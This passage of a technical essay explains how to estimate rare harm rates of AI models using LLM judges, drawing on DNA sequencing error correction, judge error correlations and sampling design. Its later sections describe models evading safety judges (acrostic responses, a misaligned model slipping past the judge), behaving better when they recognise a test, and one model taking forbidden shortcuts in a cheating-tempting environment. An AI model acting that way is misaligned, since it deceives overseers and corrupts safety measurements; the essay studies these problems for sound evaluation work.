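If the tester knows r and f, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Writing m for the measured rate, the formula becomes m = f + (r − f)θ, so

θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the Pinterest example, it corrects the measured 0.19% to 0.1%.

The tester has to estimate r and f from a calibration set, a collection of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction still works if the calibration set has a different harm rate from the test. This helps when harms are rare. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 randomly chosen responses would contain about one harmful response, which is too few to estimate sensitivity, so the tester needs to add harmful responses from elsewhere.

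The uncertainty of the corrected rate depends on all three estimates:

variance of θ ≈ [Var(m) + θ² Var(r) + (1 − θ)² Var(f)] / (r − f)².

When θ is small, uncertainty about r hardly matters because it is multiplied by θ², while uncertainty about f counts almost in full. Dobi and colleagues therefore use most of their human checks on items without violations. They apply the correction only when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias is nearly as large as the changes they want to detect.

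### Too few labels and estimates below zero

Even a calibration set that seems large may be too small to estimate f precisely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge model decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so r was 87.1% and f was 3.2%. If this judge matched 10% of the pairs in a large sample, the corrected rate would be 8.1%. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, and over that range the corrected rate falls from about 11% to 1%.

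Measuring rare harms requires much better evidence about f. If a judge wrongly flags none of 200 harmless responses, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit on f of about 1.5%, which is 15 times a harm rate of 0.1%.

When the estimate of f is higher than the measured rate, the corrected rate is negative. The reviewer study sets such results to zero, which avoids an impossible number but can make a failed correction look like a true rate of zero.

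Three of Ravikumar's four corrected rates for films came out below zero, apparently because of a single mistake by the judge. The published figures imply that the judge got only one of the 43 hand-labelled films wrong, reporting one of the 40 catalogued films as missing. That mistake sets f at 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four measured rates (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%). Ravikumar instead attributes the negative rates to having only three hand-labelled films that were missing from the catalogue.

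Ravikumar relies on the uncorrected rates and argues for choosing the judge whose false positives and misses come closest to cancelling. The chosen judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other on 201 titles, so its measured rate was off by only 4 percentage points. However, whether errors cancel depends on the true rate. In the Pinterest example, the judge's measured rate is almost exactly right when the true rate is 1%, but nearly double the true rate when the true rate is 0.1%.

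### Error rates that change with the model

The correction also assumes that r and f are the same in the calibration set and in the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when a tester compares two models. Fiedler had judge models mark exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, r − f for one judge was 0.38 with Qwen's answers but only 0.09 with Gemma's. Since the correction divides by r − f, a value of 0.09 magnifies any mistake about elevenfold. In one biology comparison, using the same calibration for both models led the correction to rank the more accurate model lower, with high confidence.

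Safety comparisons seem open to the same problem. If new training made a model explain its refusals at greater length, a judge like the one in *SARSteer* would flag more of them, and the safer model could look worse. Angell and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that a strongly misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways that evade the judge. The judge would then be least sensitive for the model that most needed testing. Sequencing doesn't have this second problem, because DNA can't adapt to the machine that reads it.

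### A judge that flags nothing

If the judge flags nothing, m is zero and the corrected rate is −f/(r − f), which is zero or less whatever the true rate is.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automated quality check with human review of full transcripts from an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. Over all batches, the check caught about 18% of the recurring problems.

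Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero from such a check puts no limit on the true rate. This is correct if nothing else is known about the check's sensitivity. If the sensitivity were known to be 20%, no flags in 100 conversations would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 15% of conversations had defects. But a check that missed all 23 known defects may have a sensitivity of zero, in which case even a million unflagged conversations would put no limit on the defect rate.

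When the check does flag something, the correction can be very large. With a sensitivity of about 20%, a measured defect rate of 10% implies a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the error rates. Zhang and colleagues call this range illustrative because they never measured the false positive rate and they measured sensitivity over recurring problems rather than individual replies. The measured rate is too low here because the defects are common and the check misses most of them. In the Pinterest example, it was too high.

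Most of the failure, however, came from the test setup rather than judge error. The judge model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described faults with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and in 113 of the 114 cases the judge lowered the score for brand voice. The check did not use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A better judge model would not have changed the zero, so the figure of one in five describes the whole test setup, including a fault in how the company built it.

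The study covers one product and routine ordering mistakes, not harmful answers. Its test conversations overrepresented the kinds that the check handled worst, so the check would probably catch a larger share of mistakes with real customers.

### More efficient corrections

Several statisticians have looked for corrections that get more out of the same human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with prediction-powered inference, in which people label a random part of the test responses. The tester calculates how far the judge's rate on that part exceeds the human rate, then subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on the remaining responses. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people.

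Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The intervals from PPI++ and two equivalent methods were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true value about as often as intended. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about a number between 0% and 100%.

This advantage may not hold for rare harms, since the simulations in the same paper covered only true rates from 10% to 90%. If people label 200 random responses in the Pinterest example, there is an 80% chance that they agree with the judge on all 200. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at 0.19%. Adding harmful responses to the calibration set would bias the ordinary form of this method, as Lee and colleagues show. A tester can avoid the bias by choosing each response for labelling with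 a known probability and then reweighting, as Pinterest does when it estimates r and f.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates θ, r and f together, and restricts r and f to ranges that the human labels make plausible. On a dataset of safe and unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, this cut the mean squared error by about 9%. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence cut it by up to 30% or slightly more, equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels. However, the estimate remains biased if the ranges are wrong. When r and f are fixed at slightly wrong values, an error in f biases the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in r. At a harm rate of 0.1%, that is 999 times as much, so even the newer methods depend on a good estimate of the false positive rate.

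### When people disagree about harm

A DNA molecule has one letter at each position, whether or not anyone can read it. The SMaHT researchers left ambiguous positions out of their scoring, but better sequencing could in principle resolve them. Whether a model's response is harmful doesn't always have one correct answer. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a chemistry explanation that stops just short of instructions is harmful, without either misreading it. In such cases, some of the judge error included in r and f is really disagreement about what "harmful" means.

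Human labels can depend on the model judges they are meant to check. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected 2,123 conversations between people and the companion chatbot Replika. A human annotator and 20 models each sorted the conversations into eight kinds of harm or none. The annotator agreed moderately with the models' most common answer (Cohen's kappa of 0.59). The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers, and the researchers scored the same models against the revised labels. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%, but some of it may reflect labels that the annotator changed because of the models' answers.

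Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them missed an error, rather than because they define errors differently. When two people separately checked 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Zhang and colleagues judged that in seven of the eight disagreements, one person had overlooked a real defect.

One way to handle borderline cases is to use a written policy, so that the judge decides only whether content breaks a stated rule, not whether it is harmful. Pinterest does this, and its experts find that the judge's false positives are typically borderline material close to the rule and rarely innocent content. The company still counts them as errors because it defines its measure by the written policy.

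This makes r and f meaningful and lets testers who use the same policy compare their results. Reviewers still disagree, however. Three trained reviewers voting on each item scored about 3 F1 points higher against the experts' labels than a single reviewer did, so individual reviewers must apply the rules somewhat differently. Pinterest's experts also keep finding ambiguities in the policy and clarifying it, and the company periodically relabels older content so that its figures stay comparable. A sequencing laboratory may reanalyse old reads with better software, but it never has to because the definition of an A has changed.

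The choice of policy matters most when harm is rare. In the Pinterest example, about half of the flags were false. If most of those were borderline, a slightly stricter policy would make them true violations and nearly double the true rate, with no change in the content.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, puts disputed responses in a separate category and excludes them from its rates of safe and unsafe responses. For a rare harm, reporting the rate both with and without them would be more informative. If 10,000 responses include 10 that are clearly harmful and 30 that are disputed, the harm rate is 0.1% if only the clear cases count as harmful and 0.4% if the disputed ones count too. Drawing more responses would make both figures more precise but would not bring them closer together.

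## Whether repeated reading removes the errors

Drawing more responses doesn't correct the judge's errors, but judging each response more than once might. Sequencing laboratories have cut their error rate from about one letter in 100 or 1,000 to a few in a billion by reading each DNA molecule several times and comparing the results. Repeated judging may not work as well, because the gain depends on how often the same mistake recurs from one judgment to the next.

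### Tags, families and consensus

The two strands of a DNA molecule hold the same information, since an A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a C always faces a G. Duplex sequencing uses each strand to check the other. Kennedy, Salk and colleagues (2013), in *Ultra-Sensitive Sequencing Reveals an Age-Related Increase in Somatic Mitochondrial Mutations*, describe the steps:

1. The laboratory attaches a random 12-letter tag to each end of every DNA fragment.
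2. It copies both strands many times, and each copy inherits the tags.
3. After sequencing, software sorts the reads into families, one for each original strand.
4. At each position, the software takes the letter that the family agrees on. The result is the single-strand consensus.
5. It compares the consensus from the two strands and keeps a letter only if they match. The result is the duplex consensus.

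Two 12-letter tags allow about 280 trillion combinations, so different molecules rarely get the same pair. If the machine misreads a letter at random, the mistake appears in one read, and taking the majority letter across the family removes it. Salk and Kennedy (2019), in *Next‐Generation Genotoxicology*, put the error rate at about 1% before correction and about one in 100,000 after the single-strand step.

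### When a whole family is wrong

Random machine errors can't explain a rate as high as one in 100,000. In *Estimating Exceptionally Rare Germline and Somatic Mutation Frequencies via Next Generation Sequencing*, Eboreime, Choi and colleagues (2016) used a single-strand method on testis tissue, with at least three reads per family. They calculated a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ that three good-quality reads would show the same wrong letter by accident. But the apparent mutation rate was 2.6 per 100,000 letters for the changes that DNA damage typically causes, and about 0.15 per 100,000 for the others. The true rate is around one in 100 million, so nearly all of these apparent mutations were errors shared by every read in a family.

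Eboreime and colleagues traced most of the damage-related errors to the first two rounds of copying. If chemical damage causes the copying enzyme to read a C as a T, the first copy is wrong, and every copy descended from it inherits the mistake. All the reads in that family can then show the same wrong letter, and more reads from it would only repeat the error.

The duplex step catches this error because the other strand still has the G that faced the original C, whereas a true mutation would have put an A there. The two strands don't match, so the software drops the position. The error would survive only if the other strand acquired a matching error. If each strand had an independent error rate of one in 100,000, that would happen about once in 10 billion letters.

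In practice, duplex sequencing has typically had an error rate of about one in 10 million, according to *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025). The excess errors arise when the DNA is prepared. Enzymes that repair the frayed ends of a fragment use one strand as the template for the other, so they can copy an error from one strand to the other.

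### What targeted NanoSeq found

Lawson and colleagues developed targeted NanoSeq, a version of duplex sequencing that avoids this transfer by cutting and preparing the fragments differently. Its error rate is below 0.5 per 100 million letters. They tested the preparation on umbilical cord blood, because a newborn's blood cells carry only about one mutation per 100 million letters. Standard duplex sequencing made up to 15 errors per 100 million letters, many times the number of real mutations, while NanoSeq gave mutation rates consistent with earlier measurements.

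The team then sequenced 239 genes in cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers and in blood from 371 of them. They found 341,682 mutations in the swabs, 95.5% of which were each seen in only one DNA molecule. They identified 46 genes in which mutations help cells in the lining of the mouth outgrow their neighbours, and estimated that the swabs contained more than 62,000 such "driver" mutations. In older people, 10% to 20% of the cells in the lining carried one.

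Ordinary sequencing at 300× needs a seven-read threshold, which would have made these results impossible. The swabs yielded about 600 billion duplex letters, so an error rate of five per billion would produce at most about 3,000 false mutations, or 1% of those found. An error rate of one in 10 million would have produced about 60,000.

Agreement between strands doesn't rule out every error. Contaminating DNA passes the duplex check because its two strands match each other. The team therefore excluded 132 swabs that contained too much non-human DNA, from sources such as food, and 17 that contained another person's DNA. Reads aligned to the wrong place in the genome can also pass, so the team filtered them out separately.

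### The price of a usable molecule

NanoSeq requires at least two reads from each strand, or four per molecule, and only some molecules reach that number. Other groups require three reads per strand. Stoler, Arbeithuber and colleagues (2020), in *Family reunion via error correction*, explain that the amount of starting DNA has to be right. If there is too much, the reads spread over so many molecules that most families are too small to use, and if there is too little, the laboratory reads the same few molecules over and over.

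Many families also lack a partner. One dataset that Stoler and colleagues analysed had 20,745 duplex molecules and apparently about 77,000 single-strand families with no match. Reading errors in the tags caused part of the loss by separating reads from their families. Correcting the tags raised the number of duplex molecules by 12% in that dataset and by 16% in another. A laboratory can also keep the unpaired strands, as *High efficiency error suppression for accurate detection of low-frequency variants* does, but those strands have had no duplex check.

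### The joint error of two readings

The same reasoning gives the probability that two readings of a model's response are both wrong. Let each reading be wrong with probability e. Let X₁ be 1 if the first reading is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. Each has a mean of e and a variance of e(1 − e). Their covariance is P(both wrong) − e², and their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance. Therefore

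P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e).

| Error rate of one reading | Both wrong, ρ = 0 | Both wrong, ρ = 0.1 | Both wrong, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.030% |

A second independent reading cuts a 1% error rate to 0.01%. If the two readings' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.3, the second reading cuts the rate only to about 0.3%. A more accurate judge would not improve by a larger factor, because when the error rate e is small, the e² term almost vanishes and the joint error is close to ρe.

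The formula shows that duplex sequencing can tolerate very little correlation between errors on the two DNA strands. If each strand has an error rate of one in 100,000 and the duplex error rate is one in 10 million, ρ is only about 0.01, yet the duplex rate is 1,000 times what it would be if the errors were independent. For NanoSeq, ρ is below about 0.0005. These figures are rough because single-strand error rates vary with the method and the sample, but the correlations between language-model judges are far higher.

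### Asking the same judge again

Running the same judge repeatedly removes only the error that varies between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. A vote over 11 runs was enough to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts are probably more stable in most judging tasks. In a safety evaluation, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored the same outputs three times with one judge, and the scores barely changed.

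A stable verdict can still be wrong. One of Yagubyan's judges favoured whichever answer came first in 21 of the 29 pairs, even after 50 runs. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports a similar problem with models answering questions rather than judging. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than a smaller model's, but no more accurate.

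Suppose, as a made-up example, that out of 1,000 harmless responses, a judge wrongly flags 3 on every reading and has a one in ten chance of flagging each of another 70 on any independent reading. One reading produces 10 false flags on average. Requiring two flags in two readings reduces the average to 3.7, and requiring three in three reduces it to 3.07. Further readings can't bring it below 3 because the judge flags those three responses every time, just as an error in the first copy of a DNA molecule is passed on to the whole family descended from that copy.

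### Other prompts, other models and people

Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help very little. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used three equivalent wordings with one judge, and acknowledges that all three may share systematic errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much different judges share errors. Nine judges from seven developers classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

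The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is 2.2 for the nine judges. At that correlation it can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, however many similar judges a tester adds. New wordings and a higher temperature left the figure almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. By Kohli's estimate, independent judges with the same error rates would have been right 94% of the time by majority vote. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases.

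Models from different families (developers or product lines) share somewhat fewer errors than models from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured this with 21 judge set-ups that checked labels for online products. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 open models whether a fixed set of claims was true, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the answer from a model's internal values. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) compared the mistakes of 15 models on questions with known answers.

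| Study | Task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | True or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed questions | Knowledge and mathematics | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Changing the model family lowers the correlation in every row, but never close to zero. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. This may be partly because good models fail on the same hard cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even across developers. A tester who picks the most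 accurate judges may therefore also pick those most likely to make the same mistakes.

A panel can still be worth having. The 21 set-ups in *SynthAVE* amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge.

Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical about mixing families. With the probes in the table, mixing reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe the share rose slightly. But those probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, so chance overlap (the e² term) made up about half of the shared error. Chance overlap is negligible for a judge with a 1% false positive rate, and the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, would cut the shared error from 0.37% to 0.27%. Mixing families may therefore help more with rare false flags than their result suggests, if correlations are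 similar at such low error rates.

People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human readers provide 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This overstates their independence, because the majority's answer is treated as correct and mistakes that most readers make aren't counted. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Neither study shows how often a person and a model make the same mistake, which is what matters when a person checks a model's verdicts.

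### One text, many readers

Repeated judging has some advantages over repeated sequencing. A tester can reread a stored response without damaging it, including years later with a better judge. Rereading also avoids two problems of sequencing, misread tags and lost DNA strands.

The two strands of a DNA molecule are separate physical records, and damage to one usually leaves the other intact. A language model's response has no such second record. All judges read the same text, so whatever misleads one can also mislead the others. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, all seven safety judges missed most of the harmful responses written as acrostics, in which the first letters spell out a message. Other failures were specific to one judge, such as PolyGuard flagging nearly all the harmless responses to several role-play prompts. A second judge could correct PolyGuard's mistake but would probably miss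 the acrostics too.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features swayed juries of safety judges less than single judges, but apologetic wording and the order of the responses still influenced even the best jury. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice, and that disagreement between them varied with the safety criterion. A single average correlation can therefore hide large differences between kinds of harm.

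Independent evidence about the same response would be closer to a second DNA strand than another opinion on its text would. For instance, if the response contains code, a tester could run the code in isolation and see what it does.

### How many readings are worth buying

To decide whether a second reading is worthwhile, a tester needs to know what share of the first reading's errors it repeats. Dividing the joint error by e gives this share as

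e + ρ(1 − e),

which is close to ρ when errors are rare.

In the Pinterest example, a judge flagged 90 true violations and about 100 harmless items out of 100,000. To remove false flags, the company would need to reread only the 190 flagged items. Independent readings would leave almost no false flags. A correlation of 0.3 between readings would leave about 30, along with about 84 of the true violations, so false flags would fall from 53% to 26% of all flags. By rereading 100 false flags that people had already identified, a tester could measure the share that the judge flags again to within about 9 percentage points. A sequencing laboratory cannot limit rereading to the unusual molecules, because it copies all the molecules together before it knows which ones look unusual.

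Finding missed harms takes far more work, because the tester has to reread everything the first judge passed. In the same example, a second reading of the other 99,810 items would find about 6 of the 10 missed violations, again with a correlation of 0.3. It would also add about 70 false flags.

With three or more readings, pairwise correlations do not determine how many errors survive a unanimous vote. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 harmless responses, and every pair shares 3 of those errors. All three judges may be wrong on the same 3 responses, in which case a unanimous vote leaves 3 false flags, or each pair may share a different 3, in which case it leaves none. The pairwise correlation is 0.29 in both cases. Chen found that all 67 models in a pool failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations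 predicted 2.3%. The observed 5.2% is only 17 problems, but the lower end of its 95% interval, 3.0%, is still above the prediction.

A tester should therefore count how many known errors remain after each additional reading, separately for each kind of harm, and stop when another reading would remove too few to be worthwhile. This requires human labels, although Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't. They give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false.

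A safety tester could similarly ask two judges whether a response is harmful and, separately, whether it is harmless. The check gives only a minimum for the errors the judges share, because judges that consistently call a harmful response harmless give no contradictory answers. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors.

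## Whether more draws add information about behaviour in use

Kaur's sample sizes, like all results from the binomial formula, assume independent draws from the right population. Two responses to the same prompt tend to be harmful or harmless together, so a thousand responses to one prompt give less information about a model's overall harm rate than one response to each of a thousand prompts. Two judges who read the same response also tend to make the same mistakes. For the estimate to apply to the model in use, the prompts must resemble the ones users send, and the model must behave in a test as it does in use.

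### Distinct molecules and duplicate reads

The amount of DNA in the tube limits what deeper sequencing can reveal. One copy of the human genome weighs about 3.3 picograms (trillionths of a gram), so 10 nanograms of DNA hold about 3,000 copies of each position. At a VAF of 0.01%, the expected number of variant copies in the tube is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance that there are none, in which case no amount of sequencing can find the variant.

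Laboratories usually copy the DNA before sequencing it, so they can produce many more reads than there were molecules. Reads that descend from the same molecule are duplicates. They help to correct reading errors, as in duplex sequencing, but they add nothing to the sample of the tissue. If a tube holds N copies of a position and n reads draw on them evenly, the number of distinct molecules read is about

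N × (1 − e^(−n/N)).

If a sample contains 3,000 copies, 3,000 reads cover about 1,900 distinct molecules, 10,000 reads cover about 2,900, and 30,000 reads cover practically all of them. If none of the 30,000 reads shows a variant, the rule of three excludes only a VAF above 0.1%, because the laboratory has sampled just 3,000 molecules. Applying the rule to the number of reads would wrongly lower that limit to 0.01%.

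The 10,000× depth that Cabello-Aguilar and colleagues recommend for a VAF of 0.1% therefore requires about 33 nanograms of DNA, even if the laboratory loses none of it. A tube with 10 nanograms has only a 58% chance of containing at least the three variant copies they require. A second sample would then help more than further reads. In the SMaHT benchmark, pooled replicates did no better than a single 300× dataset, presumably because 300 reads used only a small part of the available DNA.

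### The design effect

A model can answer the same prompt a million times without using anything up, but a tester has only so many prompts. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people in the same household, whose answers tend to be alike. They measure the loss of information by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is here the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, as in Kohli's calculation for judges. If p is the average harm rate, ρ is the variance of the harm rate between prompts divided by p(1 − p).

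Suppose 1% of prompts have a harm rate of 10% and the rest have none. The average harm rate is 0.1% and ρ is about 0.099. A tester could divide 10,000 responses in several ways:

| Prompts × responses each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of seeing no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 × 100 | 10.8 | 925 | 37% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 1.9 | 5,290 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 × 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.005% |

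A test of 100 prompts includes no risky prompt 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is 0.37. The tester would then have 10,000 harmless responses and use the rule of three to put the harm rate below 0.03%, which is less than a third of the true rate. More responses to the same prompts would strengthen this wrong conclusion. With k prompts, the effective sample size can't exceed k/ρ, or about 1,000 for 100 prompts, however many responses each one gets. This limit corresponds to the number of distinct molecules in a tube.

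In the first of two runs by Broadwater and Broadwater, with five responses per prompt, about 179 responses were harmful, but they came from only 84 prompts. Independent draws would have spread them over about 177 prompts. These counts imply a ρ of at least 0.28. Going from 5 to 150 responses per prompt multiplied the number of responses by 30 but raised the effective sample size by a factor of at most about 1.5, from roughly 13,000 to 20,000. Some of this clustering may come from a judge that repeatedly flags the same kind of harmless answer.

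Repeating a prompt is still right when the question is about that prompt. A company that sends the same instructions to a model a million times a day needs to know the harm rate for those instructions, and it can't learn that rate from responses to other prompts. A tester also needs to repeat prompts to find out which are the most dangerous.

Cost matters too, because a good new prompt may take an expert an hour to write. If adding a prompt costs c times as much as drawing a response, the most efficient number of responses per prompt for estimating the average is

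m = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

With ρ at 0.099, this is about 3 when the costs are equal and 30 when a prompt costs 100 times as much.

### How failures cluster

Larsen's study tested 876 harmful prompts at 20 combinations of seed and temperature, and most prompts got the same label every time. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% got more than one label. The average share fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, because some prompts had switched only between those two labels.

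Part of the remaining variation came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 of the prompts, and the judge labelled them inconsistently for 9. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge was inconsistent on 1 of 643 such prompts.

The 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 13% of the set, got full compliance 45.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 5.9% of all requests, so these prompts probably account for most of its compliance. A test set with few copyright requests would make the same model look much safer.

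Larsen also measured how many responses a tester needs to identify the label a prompt usually gets. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label from all 20 combinations 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% and ten matched it 97.8%. He recommends at least three responses per prompt, but this advice doesn't suit rare harms. If a prompt gets a harmful answer one time in ten, its majority label is still a refusal, so a test that drew the harmful answer would count as wrong by this measure.

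Failures can be even more concentrated in models that almost never fail. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They had three small models answer each version several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. On one template, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. In one response, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On two other templates, a single value accounted for 86% of the failures by a Qwen model and 81% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

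Majority voting increased this concentration because it removed occasional mistakes and left those that a model makes nearly every time. Kim and colleagues used this pattern to test with fewer draws. Their program learns which values cause failures, then applies importance sampling to the prompts instead of the responses. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer draws than uniform sampling, but that gain almost disappeared when each vote used 4 responses instead of 16. Most of the gains were below tenfold.

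A test with only one version of each problem would either include the troublesome value or miss it, however many responses the tester drew. This evidence comes from arithmetic in small models, but the rewrite experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that harmful requests can be just as sensitive to small changes in wording.

### When a model recognises a test

Sequencing DNA doesn't change it, but a language model may recognise from its prompt that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial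 families the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure whether models can recognise an evaluation when asked, not whether they raise the question themselves or act on the answer. Developers' reports suggest that models do raise it. Anthropic describes the rate of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and says the model doesn't always put it into words. It also reports that Sonnet 5 stated such awareness significantly more often than earlier models did.

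How much this changes a model's behaviour is harder to establish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the measured harm rates are too low or too high.

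Recent experiments have given mixed results. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests exaggerated the risk. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and a correct purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from a wrong one. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

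peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports the opposite problem. In a test environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference, with a fall from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments. The fall for Fable 5.2 is still too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

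*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do. The effect evidently varies with the model and the test, so no single correction factor will work for all.

Drawing more responses to test prompts can't correct the estimate if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response when it recognises a test, and does so 0.1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real prompts for tests, its harm rate is 0.001% in the test and 0.095% in use. A tester who drew a billion responses would get a very precise estimate that was 95 times too low for use. Training that rewards good behaviour on test-like prompts could produce this gap without any intent to deceive.

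A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request to handle a grave emergency may seem like a test even when it comes from a real user. If users will send the same requests, the model will be just as suspicious in use, so the test still represents its behaviour there. An artificial file name or exam-style format is a bigger problem because it is present only in the test.

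### Harm rates from replayed conversations

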